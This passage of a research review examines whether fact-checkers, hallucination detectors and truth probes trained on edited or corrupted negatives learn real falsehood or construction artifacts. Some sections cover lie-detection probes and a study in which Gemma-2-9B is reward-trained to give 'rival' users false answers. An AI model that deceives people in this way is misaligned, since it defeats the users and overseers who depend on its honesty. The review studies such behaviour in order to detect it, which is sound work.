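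On the real revisions, a claim-only classifier scored 50%, the same as always answering "supported". The design more or less guarantees this, because each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that doesn't. Cues in the claim's wording therefore no longer help, as with Kaushik and colleagues' revised SNLI pairs.

The label is nearly as hard to predict from the evidence alone, because each version of a sentence usually supports one claim and refutes the other. But when a revision only adds or removes information, the annotators wrote a single claim, and the less informative version may be recognizable as the "not enough information" case. The claims were also still written for the dataset, and about half of those from real revisions concern numbers. VitaminC therefore has a weaker edit signature than FEVER, but its false claims didn't occur naturally.

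VitaminC allows a comparison between altered and real revisions. An ALBERT model trained on FEVER scored 95.1% on FEVER, 79.2% on VitaminC's altered evidence and 54.8% on its real revisions. The real revisions also include a third label and many more numerical claims, so the gap between the last two figures has several causes. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised accuracy on real revisions to 86.3% and lowered accuracy on FEVER slightly, to 94.2%. When the evidence changed, the retrained model changed its verdict on 86% of FEVER claims, up from 56%.

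A second experiment, more relevant to editing, used PAWS, a set of Wikipedia sentences altered by word swaps and machine translation, with human labels for whether the meaning survived. A model trained on PAWS reached an F1 of 93.4 on that dataset. It scored 60.5 at spotting which real revisions change a fact, slightly below a rule that just measures how much of the sentence changed (63.6). A model trained on real revisions scored 83.2. Some PAWS edits preserve the meaning, so the model could not have succeeded there merely by detecting edits. It seems to have learned how word swaps change meaning, which helps little with real revisions because editors seldom scramble names.

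### Machine origin and falsehood

Detectors of machine-written fake news raise a similar question, with a language model in place of the annotator. If every fake article in a dataset comes from a model and every real one from a journalist, a detector can succeed by recognising the model's writing. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, separated falsehood from machine authorship. They had Grover, a language model trained on news, answer questions about CNN articles, discarded the nonsensical answers and labelled the rest true or false. They then trained Grover's companion detector on articles with an answer added.

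The detector was right 83% of the time when distinguishing machine answers from human ones. When all the answers came from the machine and the detector had to distinguish false from true, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the most common label. Part of that accuracy came from length, since a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. Length alone gave 56%, and on answers of up to ten words the detector was right 62% of the time. So it recognised machine origin much better than falsehood, though it could detect falsehood to some extent. A person doing the same task did about as well as the detector (F1 of 0.68 against 0.71), and another who could look things up reached 0.84.

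In the other half of the study, the researchers made false articles by deleting some occurrences of "no" and "not" from New York Times articles and inserting equally many elsewhere, in places where GPT-2 rated the new wording as likely. The detector scored 53% with two such changes and 65% with six or ten. Edits evidently need not leave a signature. Keeping the number of negations fixed and placing them fluently removed the two traces that crude edits leave most often. The 65% is harder to interpret because the study had no label-preserving edits for comparison. Some labels were also doubtful, since the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of the altered articles that human readers took for real.

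### Traces in the missing evidence

FEVER's evidence also has a construction problem. Claims labelled "not enough information" come with no evidence, so anyone who trains a model has to supply some. Thorne and colleagues tried a random Wikipedia sentence and a sentence from the page most similar to the claim. When given the correct evidence for the other two labels, their best model scored 88.0% with random sentences and 80.8% with similar ones. When the system had to find the evidence itself, it scored 23.5% with random sentences and 32.6% with similar ones. Random sentences had made the label easy to recognise, but in a way that did not carry over to the related, inconclusive text that a search returns.

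Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, studied this on SciFact. They trained the same model on different kinds of filler and tested it on 54 examples where people had confirmed that the evidence was relevant but inconclusive. When trained with a fixed placeholder, the model recognised none of these examples, although it scored perfectly on new examples with the placeholder. It recognised 22% when trained with unrelated passages, 69% with closely related but insufficient passages, and 92% with a mixture of five kinds of filler. The researchers deliberately chose the placeholder as an extreme case, but the unrelated passages are close to what Thorne and colleagues tried in 2018.

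Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model. Without any training on the task, it recognised 96% of the 54 examples, partly because it answered "not enough information" too often. After training with the placeholder, it recognised 1%, because the easy cue in the training data displaced the ability it already had. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) reports a milder version of this pattern in misinformation detectors. Detectors trained on data with planted cues, such as sentiment, came to rely on those cues. Language models without such training were worse at finding misinformation but much harder to mislead with the cues.

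## Do detectors trained on corrupted text find real errors?

Kryściński and colleagues trained FactCC, a summary checker, on automatically corrupted news sentences. They studied the output of summarisation systems and concluded that most errors involved a wrong name, number or pronoun, so their program swaps these, taking the replacement names and numbers from the same article. It also adds or removes negations.

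Some traces of this editing don't reveal the label. The program corrupts paraphrased sentences as well as original ones, so the marks of machine translation appear in both classes. It also duplicates or deletes random words in both. But swaps occur only in the incorrect class, and some are easy to spot without reading the article. The rules put people, places and institutions in one group, so the program can replace a person with a place, as when it changed "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" to "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

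The researchers trained BERT on 1,003,355 of these examples, about half of them corrupted, and tested the resulting model, FactCC, on 503 hand-labelled sentences from ten summarisation systems. FactCC scored 74.2% on balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. BERT scored 51.5% when trained on MultiNLI and 52.1% when trained on FEVER. Corrupted news sentences were better training data for this task than claims people had written for other tasks.

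Most of FactCC's mistakes involved common-sense errors, which are easy for people to notice but hard to generate with rules. A later survey, *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), argues more generally that detectors trained on rule-generated errors are limited because rules can't imitate every type of error. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) adds that FactCC fails on summaries whose wording differs greatly from the article's.

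### Corrupted summaries and real ones

To interpret the 74%, we need to know how well such a detector does on corrupted text. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, measured performance on both corrupted text and real errors. They trained three detectors on FactCC-style corruptions, and again on a second synthetic dataset. To build the second dataset, they had a paraphrasing model rewrite correct summaries and kept its tenth-best attempt, assuming it would contain the sort of error a summariser makes.

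They then tested the detectors on real summaries from two sources. CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article's wording. XSUM summaries compress a BBC article into one freely worded sentence.

| Training data | New examples of the same synthetic kind | Real CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Real XSUM summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC-style corruptions | 94–96% | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% | 52–54% |
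| 2,000 human-labelled XSUM summaries | not applicable | 56% (best detector) | 66–79% |

The detectors trained on synthetic errors lost about 20 points or more on CNN/Daily Mail and did little better than guessing on XSUM. These results don't prove that the detectors had learned to recognise editing, because a difference in the kinds of error can evidently cause a large drop by itself. In the last row of the table, which involves no edits, the best detector trained on human-labelled XSUM summaries fell from 79% to 56% on CNN/Daily Mail.

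Goyal and Durrett found such differences when they classified the errors by hand. In XSUM summaries written by BART, a summarisation model, 60% of the errors introduced information not in the article, whereas FactCC's swaps rearrange names and numbers that are already there. In CNN/Daily Mail summaries, most errors came from garbling events while shortening them. One summary said that two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

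Another problem is that the corruption method treats XSUM's reference summaries as correct, but earlier work that Goyal and Durrett cite found unsupported or false content in about 75% of them. Many training examples labelled "correct" therefore contained invented details, the error XSUM summarisers make most often. The labels were a better indicator of whether a program had corrupted the sentence than of whether the article supported it. A detector that learned to ignore invented details and look for swaps would have done well on new synthetic examples and badly on real summaries, as these detectors did.

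Edits that don't change the label would help separate these explanations. For example, a researcher could shorten "Guy Luzon" to "Luzon" and check whether the detector flags the change as an error. Without that test, the results show that performance on corrupted text is a poor guide to performance on real errors, but not how much of the gap comes from the edit signature.

### Answers leaked into the prompt

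More recent detectors look for signs of hallucination in a language model's activations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detection methods on six datasets using Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on eleven other models. They say that in four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. They describe the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as "live-generated", meaning that a model answered freely and somebody judged the answer afterwards.

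To see how far the text alone gave the label away, they used a baseline called TXTEMB, which has no access to activations:

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref)).

Here r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref is the reference answer. tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts, with common words weighted less. The cosine of two lists is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they share no words. TXTEMB's AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

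As printed, the formula compares the two answers with each other and gives the same value whichever one is being judged, so it can't rank one above the other. Hussain and Kantarcioglu may have compared each response with the reference instead. A correct response that repeats the reference would then score exactly 1, and a high AUROC would be almost guaranteed, though this wouldn't explain the much lower score on TruthfulQA. If so, the 0.98 shows only that anyone who has the correct answer can pick out the wrong one, and we can't infer from it that HaluEval's hallucinated answers have a recognisable style. A word-count classifier that sees one answer at a time would test for such a style directly.

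If the prompt contains the correct answer, a detector can compare the response with it, no matter how the wrong answer was made. This leak is separate from any edit signature, so rewriting both classes of response with the same model might remove the signature but would leave the leak. HaluEval's pairs also come from ChatGPT, so its wrong answers were written on request and may contain traces of that.

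Hussain and Kantarcioglu use their own probe, DRIFT, to estimate how much these features can inflate a score. DRIFT takes a model's average activations at four layers and feeds the differences between layers to a linear classifier. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval as supplied, but 0.62 when the model generated its own responses. This change removed both the leaked answers and ChatGPT's writing, so we can't tell how much of the 0.34 drop each caused. A detector also won't necessarily use leaked answers. SAPLMA, an older linear probe, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval with the answers in the prompt.

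One of the 22 methods tests training on edits more directly. It corrupts a response by swapping an entity, changing a number, flipping a negation or adding a claim that goes beyond the source (apparently what the paper means by a "boundary violation"), then trains a small neural network on the difference between the activations for the original and corrupted versions. It uses no human labels of hallucinations. Trained on all four corruptions, this probe scored 0.57 on RAGTruth and 0.68 on HaluBench. Training on only one type of corruption gave slightly lower scores on RAGTruth, from 0.53 to 0.54.

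A score of 0.57 is close to guessing. RAGTruth contributed 500 responses, split 153 to 347, so the score could be off by about 0.06 in either direction. The paper states both that no method significantly beat chance on RAGTruth and that this probe did. It also doesn't make clear how the method scores a new response, which has no uncorrupted original to compare with. The result is discouraging for training on corrupted text, but a mismatch between training and test inputs could also have caused it.

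### Where the results disagree

Other figures in *PARALLAX* conflict more seriously. The text puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the main table gives 0.78 for a probe based on how much activations vary across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for another method. If the 0.78 is right, the paper is wrong to describe RAGTruth as unsolved.

A diagram puts TXTEMB at about 0.50 on HaluBench, but the main table and the appendix's calculations use 0.77. This affects the paper's most positive finding, that DRIFT and SAPLMA both reach 0.91 on HaluBench. If 0.77 is correct, HaluBench isn't free of surface cues, though DRIFT and SAPLMA may still detect something that TXTEMB misses. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval also suggests that HaluBench contains surface cues, because it scored 0.73 on HaluBench and 0.51 on RAGTruth, although the two datasets supposedly belong together.

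The corruption-trained probe also has conflicting scores. On HaluEval it gets 0.54 in the main table and 0.97 in the appendix, and on TruthfulQA it gets 0.54 and 0.71. Its RAGTruth score is the same throughout. DRIFT's HaluEval score is 0.96 in the main table, 0.91 in an appendix table, and 0.64 in the transfer table's entry for a probe trained and tested on HaluEval. If 0.64 is the right baseline, the drop to 0.62 with live responses is negligible. Leaked answers are still a reason to distrust high HaluEval scores, but the paper doesn't establish how much the leakage inflates those scores, and its rankings of individual methods deserve little confidence.

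### A shortcut in text nobody edited

*RAGTruth* (2024) collects hallucinations that models produced in ordinary use, so it might seem to avoid edit artifacts. The unsupported words are marked by hand, and the examples cover answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from structured data.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a shortcut there anyway. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries, so a detector can do well by recognising the task. When the researchers simply labelled every business description a hallucination and everything else faithful, they got an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that estimates how much a model relies on the supplied text and how much on what it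 learned in training, scored 0.73 to 0.75.

Within each task ReDeEP did much worse, scoring 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions. Its overall score was higher because it tended to rank business descriptions above the other responses. The prompts for business descriptions contain JSON data, and a linear probe on the model's activations could identify that task perfectly.

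Nobody edited RAGTruth's responses, so this is not an edit signature. Natural negatives avoid traces of construction, but they can still differ from the good examples in ways that won't hold elsewhere. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a simple linear probe that scored 0.80 overall and 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks, so it had learned something besides the task. But when they tested RAGTruth-trained detectors on another question-answering dataset, the detectors scored only 0.48 to 0.55 overall.

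Their results also help explain why SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.75 on RAGTruth in their study but 0.46 in *PARALLAX*. Hussain and Kantarcioglu list their RAGTruth sample as news and question answering, which suggests it left out the business descriptions, and therefore the shortcut. Their models were also processing text written by other models, since RAGTruth's annotators had labelled responses from six older models. Hallucinations might be harder to detect with a probe when the model it monitors didn't produce them.

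Methods other than probes can also perform poorly. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six sets of hallucination metrics on the output of 37 language models and found that the metrics often disagreed with human judgements. Asking GPT-4 to judge the text worked best overall.

### Injected errors that match the model's own

If corrupted text fails because its errors are unrealistic, a dataset builder could try to copy a model's real errors more closely. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) did this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* for four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

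The researchers first trained the models on correct step-by-step solutions and studied the mistakes the models still made. They then wrote a program to insert similar mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. In a fifth of the training solutions, the program chose between one and four correct steps and inserted a wrong step and the words "Ah! I made a mistake" before each. They trained the models to notice and fix the wrong steps, but not to produce them.

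For multiplication, they checked how well the program covered the models' real errors. They collected 100 solutions with natural errors from each model. For each one, they had the program produce 10,000 wrong versions of the step where the solution first went wrong. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors exactly matched one of these versions. For 70% of Qwen2.5's errors, the program had a better than 15% chance of producing the exact error on each try.

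Wu and colleagues tested the trained models by giving them a partial solution that ended in an error and letting them continue. In multiplication, gemma-3 recognised 83% of injected errors but only 20% of natural ones, which came from the version trained on correct solutions. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of injected errors but only 8% of natural ones, although the researchers measured coverage only for multiplication. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognised 100% of injected errors and 78% of natural ones, but it corrected 99% of the injected errors and only 40% of the natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

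The training failed to transfer even when the injected errors looked like the real ones. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in context, since a model makes particular mistakes in particular places, while the program chose places at random. One possible explanation is that the model learned to react to improbable text, because an injected error is usually a step it would not have written. That would be an edit signature in the model's own probabilities, of the kind *DetectGPT* would lead us to expect.

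The other explanation is that the model checks a step by redoing the sum, without relying on any edit signature. It would then detect a random error in a sum it can do, but it would probably repeat an error it had made itself and so miss it. Qwen2.5's repeated mistakes fit this explanation. Testing each model on natural errors made by a different model would help separate the two explanations, because those errors are unedited but the model checking them might still be able to do the sum.

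The training did improve final accuracy, by about 10 percentage points on Sudoku for two of the models and by less than 5 on multiplication. Wu and colleagues also tried having language models insert the errors, but the models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or inserted implausible errors, either of which would have given a detector an easy cue.

### Critics trained on inserted bugs

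The best evidence that training on edits can transfer comes from code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a program and writes comments on its errors. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug and were asked to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

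Most of CriticGPT's training data came from code with inserted bugs. The researchers tested it on new inserted bugs and on natural bugs that ChatGPT had made and a reviewer had already caught. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. On inserted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

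In the comparison most relevant to editing, critics trained only on critiques of unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs than critics also trained on altered code, according to automatic evaluations by GPT-4. So the edited examples helped the critic with errors that nobody had inserted. McAleese and colleagues think this is because contractors agree more about which critique is better when they know what the bug is, which makes their ratings more useful for training.

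This training also rewards the critic less for relying on an edit signature. A classifier with two labels can score perfectly by detecting that a program was altered, whereas CriticGPT had to describe what was wrong, and the contractor who rated it usually knew what the bug was. Detecting an out-of-place line might have helped CriticGPT find the bug, but wouldn't have been enough to explain it.

The researchers also trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace. Larger models did steadily better, but this is harder to interpret because nearly all the altered programs contained a bug, so a model could have succeeded by finding bugs. Including edits that left the code working would have helped distinguish detecting edits from detecting bugs. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier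 was most confidently wrong, CriticGPT still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so it evidently wasn't relying only on what the classifier had learned.

Training on inserted bugs transferred only partly to natural ones. CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones before the researchers added a search procedure that tries 28 partial or complete critiques and picks the best. CriticGPT had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Similarly, in Joshi and He's model, a classifier learns to ignore whatever the editors never changed.

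Also, a person had already found each of the natural bugs in this test, and these bugs were easier to catch and less severe than the inserted ones. To look for errors that people had missed, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second reviewer gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% may partly reflect how persuasive the critiques were, and the two groups of answers were selected differently, but the gap is large. On difficult competition problems, however, critiques did not significantly help people choose the correct program.

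Later work on code has mostly tried to make the bugs more natural. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to add features to existing software and collected the bugs they introduced by accident. Agents trained to fix these bugs, using 1,200 examples, did 2% better than agents trained on 3,000 examples from other bug datasets. This suggests that accidental bugs are more useful for training, though fixing a bug is a different task from detecting one.

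Many dataset builders still insert bugs deliberately. *Tricky²* (2026), a dataset of programs with both human and machine errors, uses GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model to add one bug at a time without changing comments or formatting. *Tricky²* acknowledges that natural model errors would be more realistic but calls collecting them at scale infeasible. *BuggyMLE* (2026) inserts bugs into machine-learning code and rates each one from 1 (obvious sabotage) to 5 (ordinary oversight). Researchers can use these ratings to check whether a detector does worse as the bugs become more realistic.

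Natural errors in code can also be labeled without editing anything, by running the program. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a critic using the results of such runs. On a sample of 250 programming problems, the critic helped a code-writing model reduce all seven types of failure the paper tracked, with a 28% relative drop in crashes. The method needs an executable test for every training prompt, and such tests are rarely available for a news summary or a chatbot's account of what it has done.

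## What do truth probes learn from true statements turned false?

Short factual statements avoid many of the complications of summaries and code. They have no source document to check, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, and the label comes from a table of facts. They are also an unusually pure case of editing, because most of the false statements are true ones with one item swapped.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced an early set of this kind, with 6,084 sentences on six topics. For five topics, the sentences came from tables. A true sentence combined an item with one of its own properties, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". A false one took the property from another row, which gave hydrogen the number 34. For the sixth topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote true statements and then their opposites.

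If the other row had the same value, Azaria and Mitchell drew another row, so common values appear more often in true statements than in false ones, as in the earlier example about cities in China. They always tested their classifier on a topic they had left out of training, so it could not benefit from such skews.

That classifier was SAPLMA, which later hallucination studies re-tested. It was originally a small neural network, but most later work uses linear probes. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer, using its activations at the end of the statement.

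Logistic regression finds the weights that best fit the labels. Marks and Tegmark use a simpler probe, whose direction θ is the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. When test statements resemble the training ones, a variant of this probe replaces θ with Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ describes how activations vary among statements with the same label. This discounts directions in which statements differ for reasons other than truth. It can't discount a trace found in every false statement and no true one, because that trace doesn't vary within either class.

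At the best layer, SAPLMA averaged 71% accuracy on the held-out topics with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B. The same classifier scored only 54% with BERT's representations of the sentences. If swapping words left an obvious trace that was similar in every topic, the score with BERT would probably have been higher. But a subtler trace, such as the probability OPT assigns to the swapped-in word, might not show up in BERT's representations at all.

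### What happens when someone adds "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on other topics classified 81% to 83% of the scientific facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they scored 37% to 41%. These scores are closer to the roughly 18% expected from a probe that ignored "not" than to the roughly 82% expected from one that handled it correctly.

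Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably found some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sets. But the negated statements made up only about 3% of the new training data, so handling "not" correctly would have done little to improve the probes' fit to that data.

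Negation is a good test for an edit signature because it separates truth from the odd pairing that a swap creates.

| Statement | True? | Does the country fit the city? |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" | Yes | Yes |
| "The city of Baghdad is in China" | No | No |
| "The city of Baghdad is not in Iraq" | No | Yes |
| "The city of Baghdad is not in China" | Yes | No |

Suppose again that falsehood adds f to a statement's average activation and a mismatched country adds e. Among affirmative statements, the average for false statements minus the average for true ones is f + e. Among negated statements, the difference is f − e, because the true statements have the mismatched country. The average of these two differences is f, and half the gap between them is e. Negated statements provide the two combinations that a set of edited negatives lacks, which are true statements with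 a mismatched country and false statements with the matching one.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found much the same structure in several models. One direction, corresponding to f, separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. The other, corresponding to e, is sensitive to polarity (whether the statement contains a negation) and reverses when "not" appears. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions and fails on negated statements.

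Their detector, TTPD, learns both directions from simple affirmative and negated statements. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, it was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression on those lies. In the discussion below the summary, someone asked whether the general direction might be a combination of other features, such as one that would reverse on French text. The reply was that nobody could rule this out without testing every possible change in the data, but that the direction had worked on new topics and kinds of statement.

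The direction a probe finds also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on affirmative city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The layer 8 probe was nearly perfect on new affirmative statements, but its AUROC on negated ones was close to 0, meaning it ranked almost every true negated statement below the false ones. By the middle layers, the probes ranked both kinds correctly.

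At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations, and the general direction for about 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. They compared the axis separating true from false city statements without "not" to the axis for those with "not". The two axes pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then were at right angles, and finally aligned.

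Probes on early layers capture somewhat more than the surface features Poulis and colleagues suggest, because recognising that Baghdad and China don't match requires knowledge of geography. The early layers may represent whether Baghdad is in China, and later layers may apply the "not". A probe that detected only such mismatches would still catch many natural falsehoods, as long as they contained no negation.

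### Truth or likelihood?

Swapping a word to make a true statement false usually also makes the text less probable to a language model. For the city statements, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For a set of Spanish words and their English translations, the correlation was 0.95. A probe could do very well on either set by tracking probability alone.

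Negation also helps separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations.

As a further control, Marks and Tegmark built a set of 10,000 texts with no factual content to judge. Each was a passage generated by a language model, ending in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart classified the ordinary translations well but did worse than chance on sets where true statements were less probable than false ones. Adding negated city statements to an ordinary truth probe's training data improved the probe mostly on negated translations, where relying on probability would have hurt it.

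Their number statements are better evidence that a probe can learn something other than swapping. They compare every ordered pair drawn from 45 numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, using "larger" or "smaller", so making false statements didn't require altering true ones. When the "larger" and "smaller" sets are combined, each number appears in each position equally often in true and false statements, so no single word predicts the label. Probes trained on the combined set scored above 95% on the translations with the two larger models. These probes can't have learned traces of swapped words, because their training data had none, but their scores on the translations don't show whether they learned truth or likelihood.

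In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended this strategy to more than 40 datasets and found that more varied training data helped a probe more than a larger amount of data did. Joshi and He had found the same about varying the types of edit in language inference.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether a model uses the direction a probe finds. They added the direction to the model's activations while it judged whether a translation was correct. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones, or rejected true ones as confidently as false ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of averages computed from city statements with and without "not" scored 0.85 for making false statements look true and 0.97 for making true statements look false.

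But the direction from the nonfactual passages scored 0.70 and 0.54, despite being a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this. Truth and probability are so closely correlated on the translations that the experiment could hardly separate the two, so repeating it on negated translations would be more informative.

Azaria and Mitchell had already tested SAPLMA on natural negatives. They gave OPT-6.7b a true statement and let it write another, always choosing the most probable next word. Three people checked the resulting 245 statements and found about half false. SAPLMA, trained on the swapped sentences, classified only 56% to 64% of the 245 correctly, depending on the layer, and its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.76.

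The probe called about 70% of these sentences true, which led Azaria and Mitchell to suspect that it accepted anything plausible. A detector that partly responds to likelihood would be expected to do this, because OPT had chosen every word for being probable. Some labels were also debatable. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though it is true in winter. The AUROC shows that the probe had learned something that helps detect natural errors, but the classifier using BERT's representations reached 0.60, so wording may account for some of the probe's performance.

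### Probes that find what the builder planted

One way to see whether a probe can latch on to an irrelevant feature is to insert one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, did this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that tries to find what a model knows without any labels. From a question such as "Are cats mammals?" it makes two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". After removing the average difference between the two endings, it trains a probe to minimise

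[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy both.

A probe can make both terms zero by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether the answer is yes or whether the question ends in a particular word. If h is 1 when the question has the feature and 0 when it doesn't, the probe outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

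Farquhar and colleagues then showed that this happens in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, about the sentiment of film reviews, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted the sentiment well without these words, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. The other two methods sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

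A more natural insertion had a similar effect. When the prompt randomly said "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general views but didn't give her opinion of each text. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her opinion of the texts those views concerned.

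Levinstein and Herrmann got this kind of result without planting anything, by training CCS on factual statements paired with their negations. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true. The probe had learned to detect negation, which CCS's step of subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent.

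The word "Banana" was unrelated to the sentiment, so correct labels would have taught a supervised probe to ignore it. When a dataset's negatives are made by editing, correct labels can't teach a probe to ignore the edit, because it appears in all of the negatives and none of the positives.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a supervised version of the problem in a small game. The prompt tells a model the value of a secret flag, either 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should answer an ally truthfully and give a rival the opposite value. It answers in a letter code that changes every time, which separates the answer's meaning from the letter that expresses it.

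If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the task prescribes are the same in every example, so the probe could be detecting either. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. Affirmative city statements have the same problem, because "true" and "the country fits" are identical labels for them.

With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered rivals falsely every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies had an AUROC with rivals of 0.006 for truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

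A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value could still be read from them. The 0.006 score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The probe that scored 1.000 had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

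Aliasing leaves open whether a probe learns the right property. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the flag, the probes trained on allies scored 0.82 and 0.97 on truth. With Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared probes trained under two different system prompts. On one prompt variant, both probes scored perfectly with allies, but with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Held-out examples of the kind used in training could not have shown which probe would score well with rivals.

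The prompt states the flag's value, so even the better probe may just be reading a copy of it that the model has retained. Jayabahu made a version where the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model reliably deceived rivals in that version, so the full result still depends on the game with a stated value.

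A probe's ability to read a value also doesn't mean that the model uses it. Adding the better probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

### Truth or coherence?

The evidence most clearly separates truth from polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmed or negated. In later layers, the general truth direction still distinguishes true statements from false ones when some are negated. Likelihood explains some of the probes' success, but not why some probes work where true statements are less probable than false ones. Truth is harder to separate from coherence, meaning agreement with what is common in the model's training text or with the rest of the prompt.

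Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how a truth direction could arise from coherence alone. They argue that falsehoods tend to appear together, so detecting one helps a model predict the next. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were randomly distributed.

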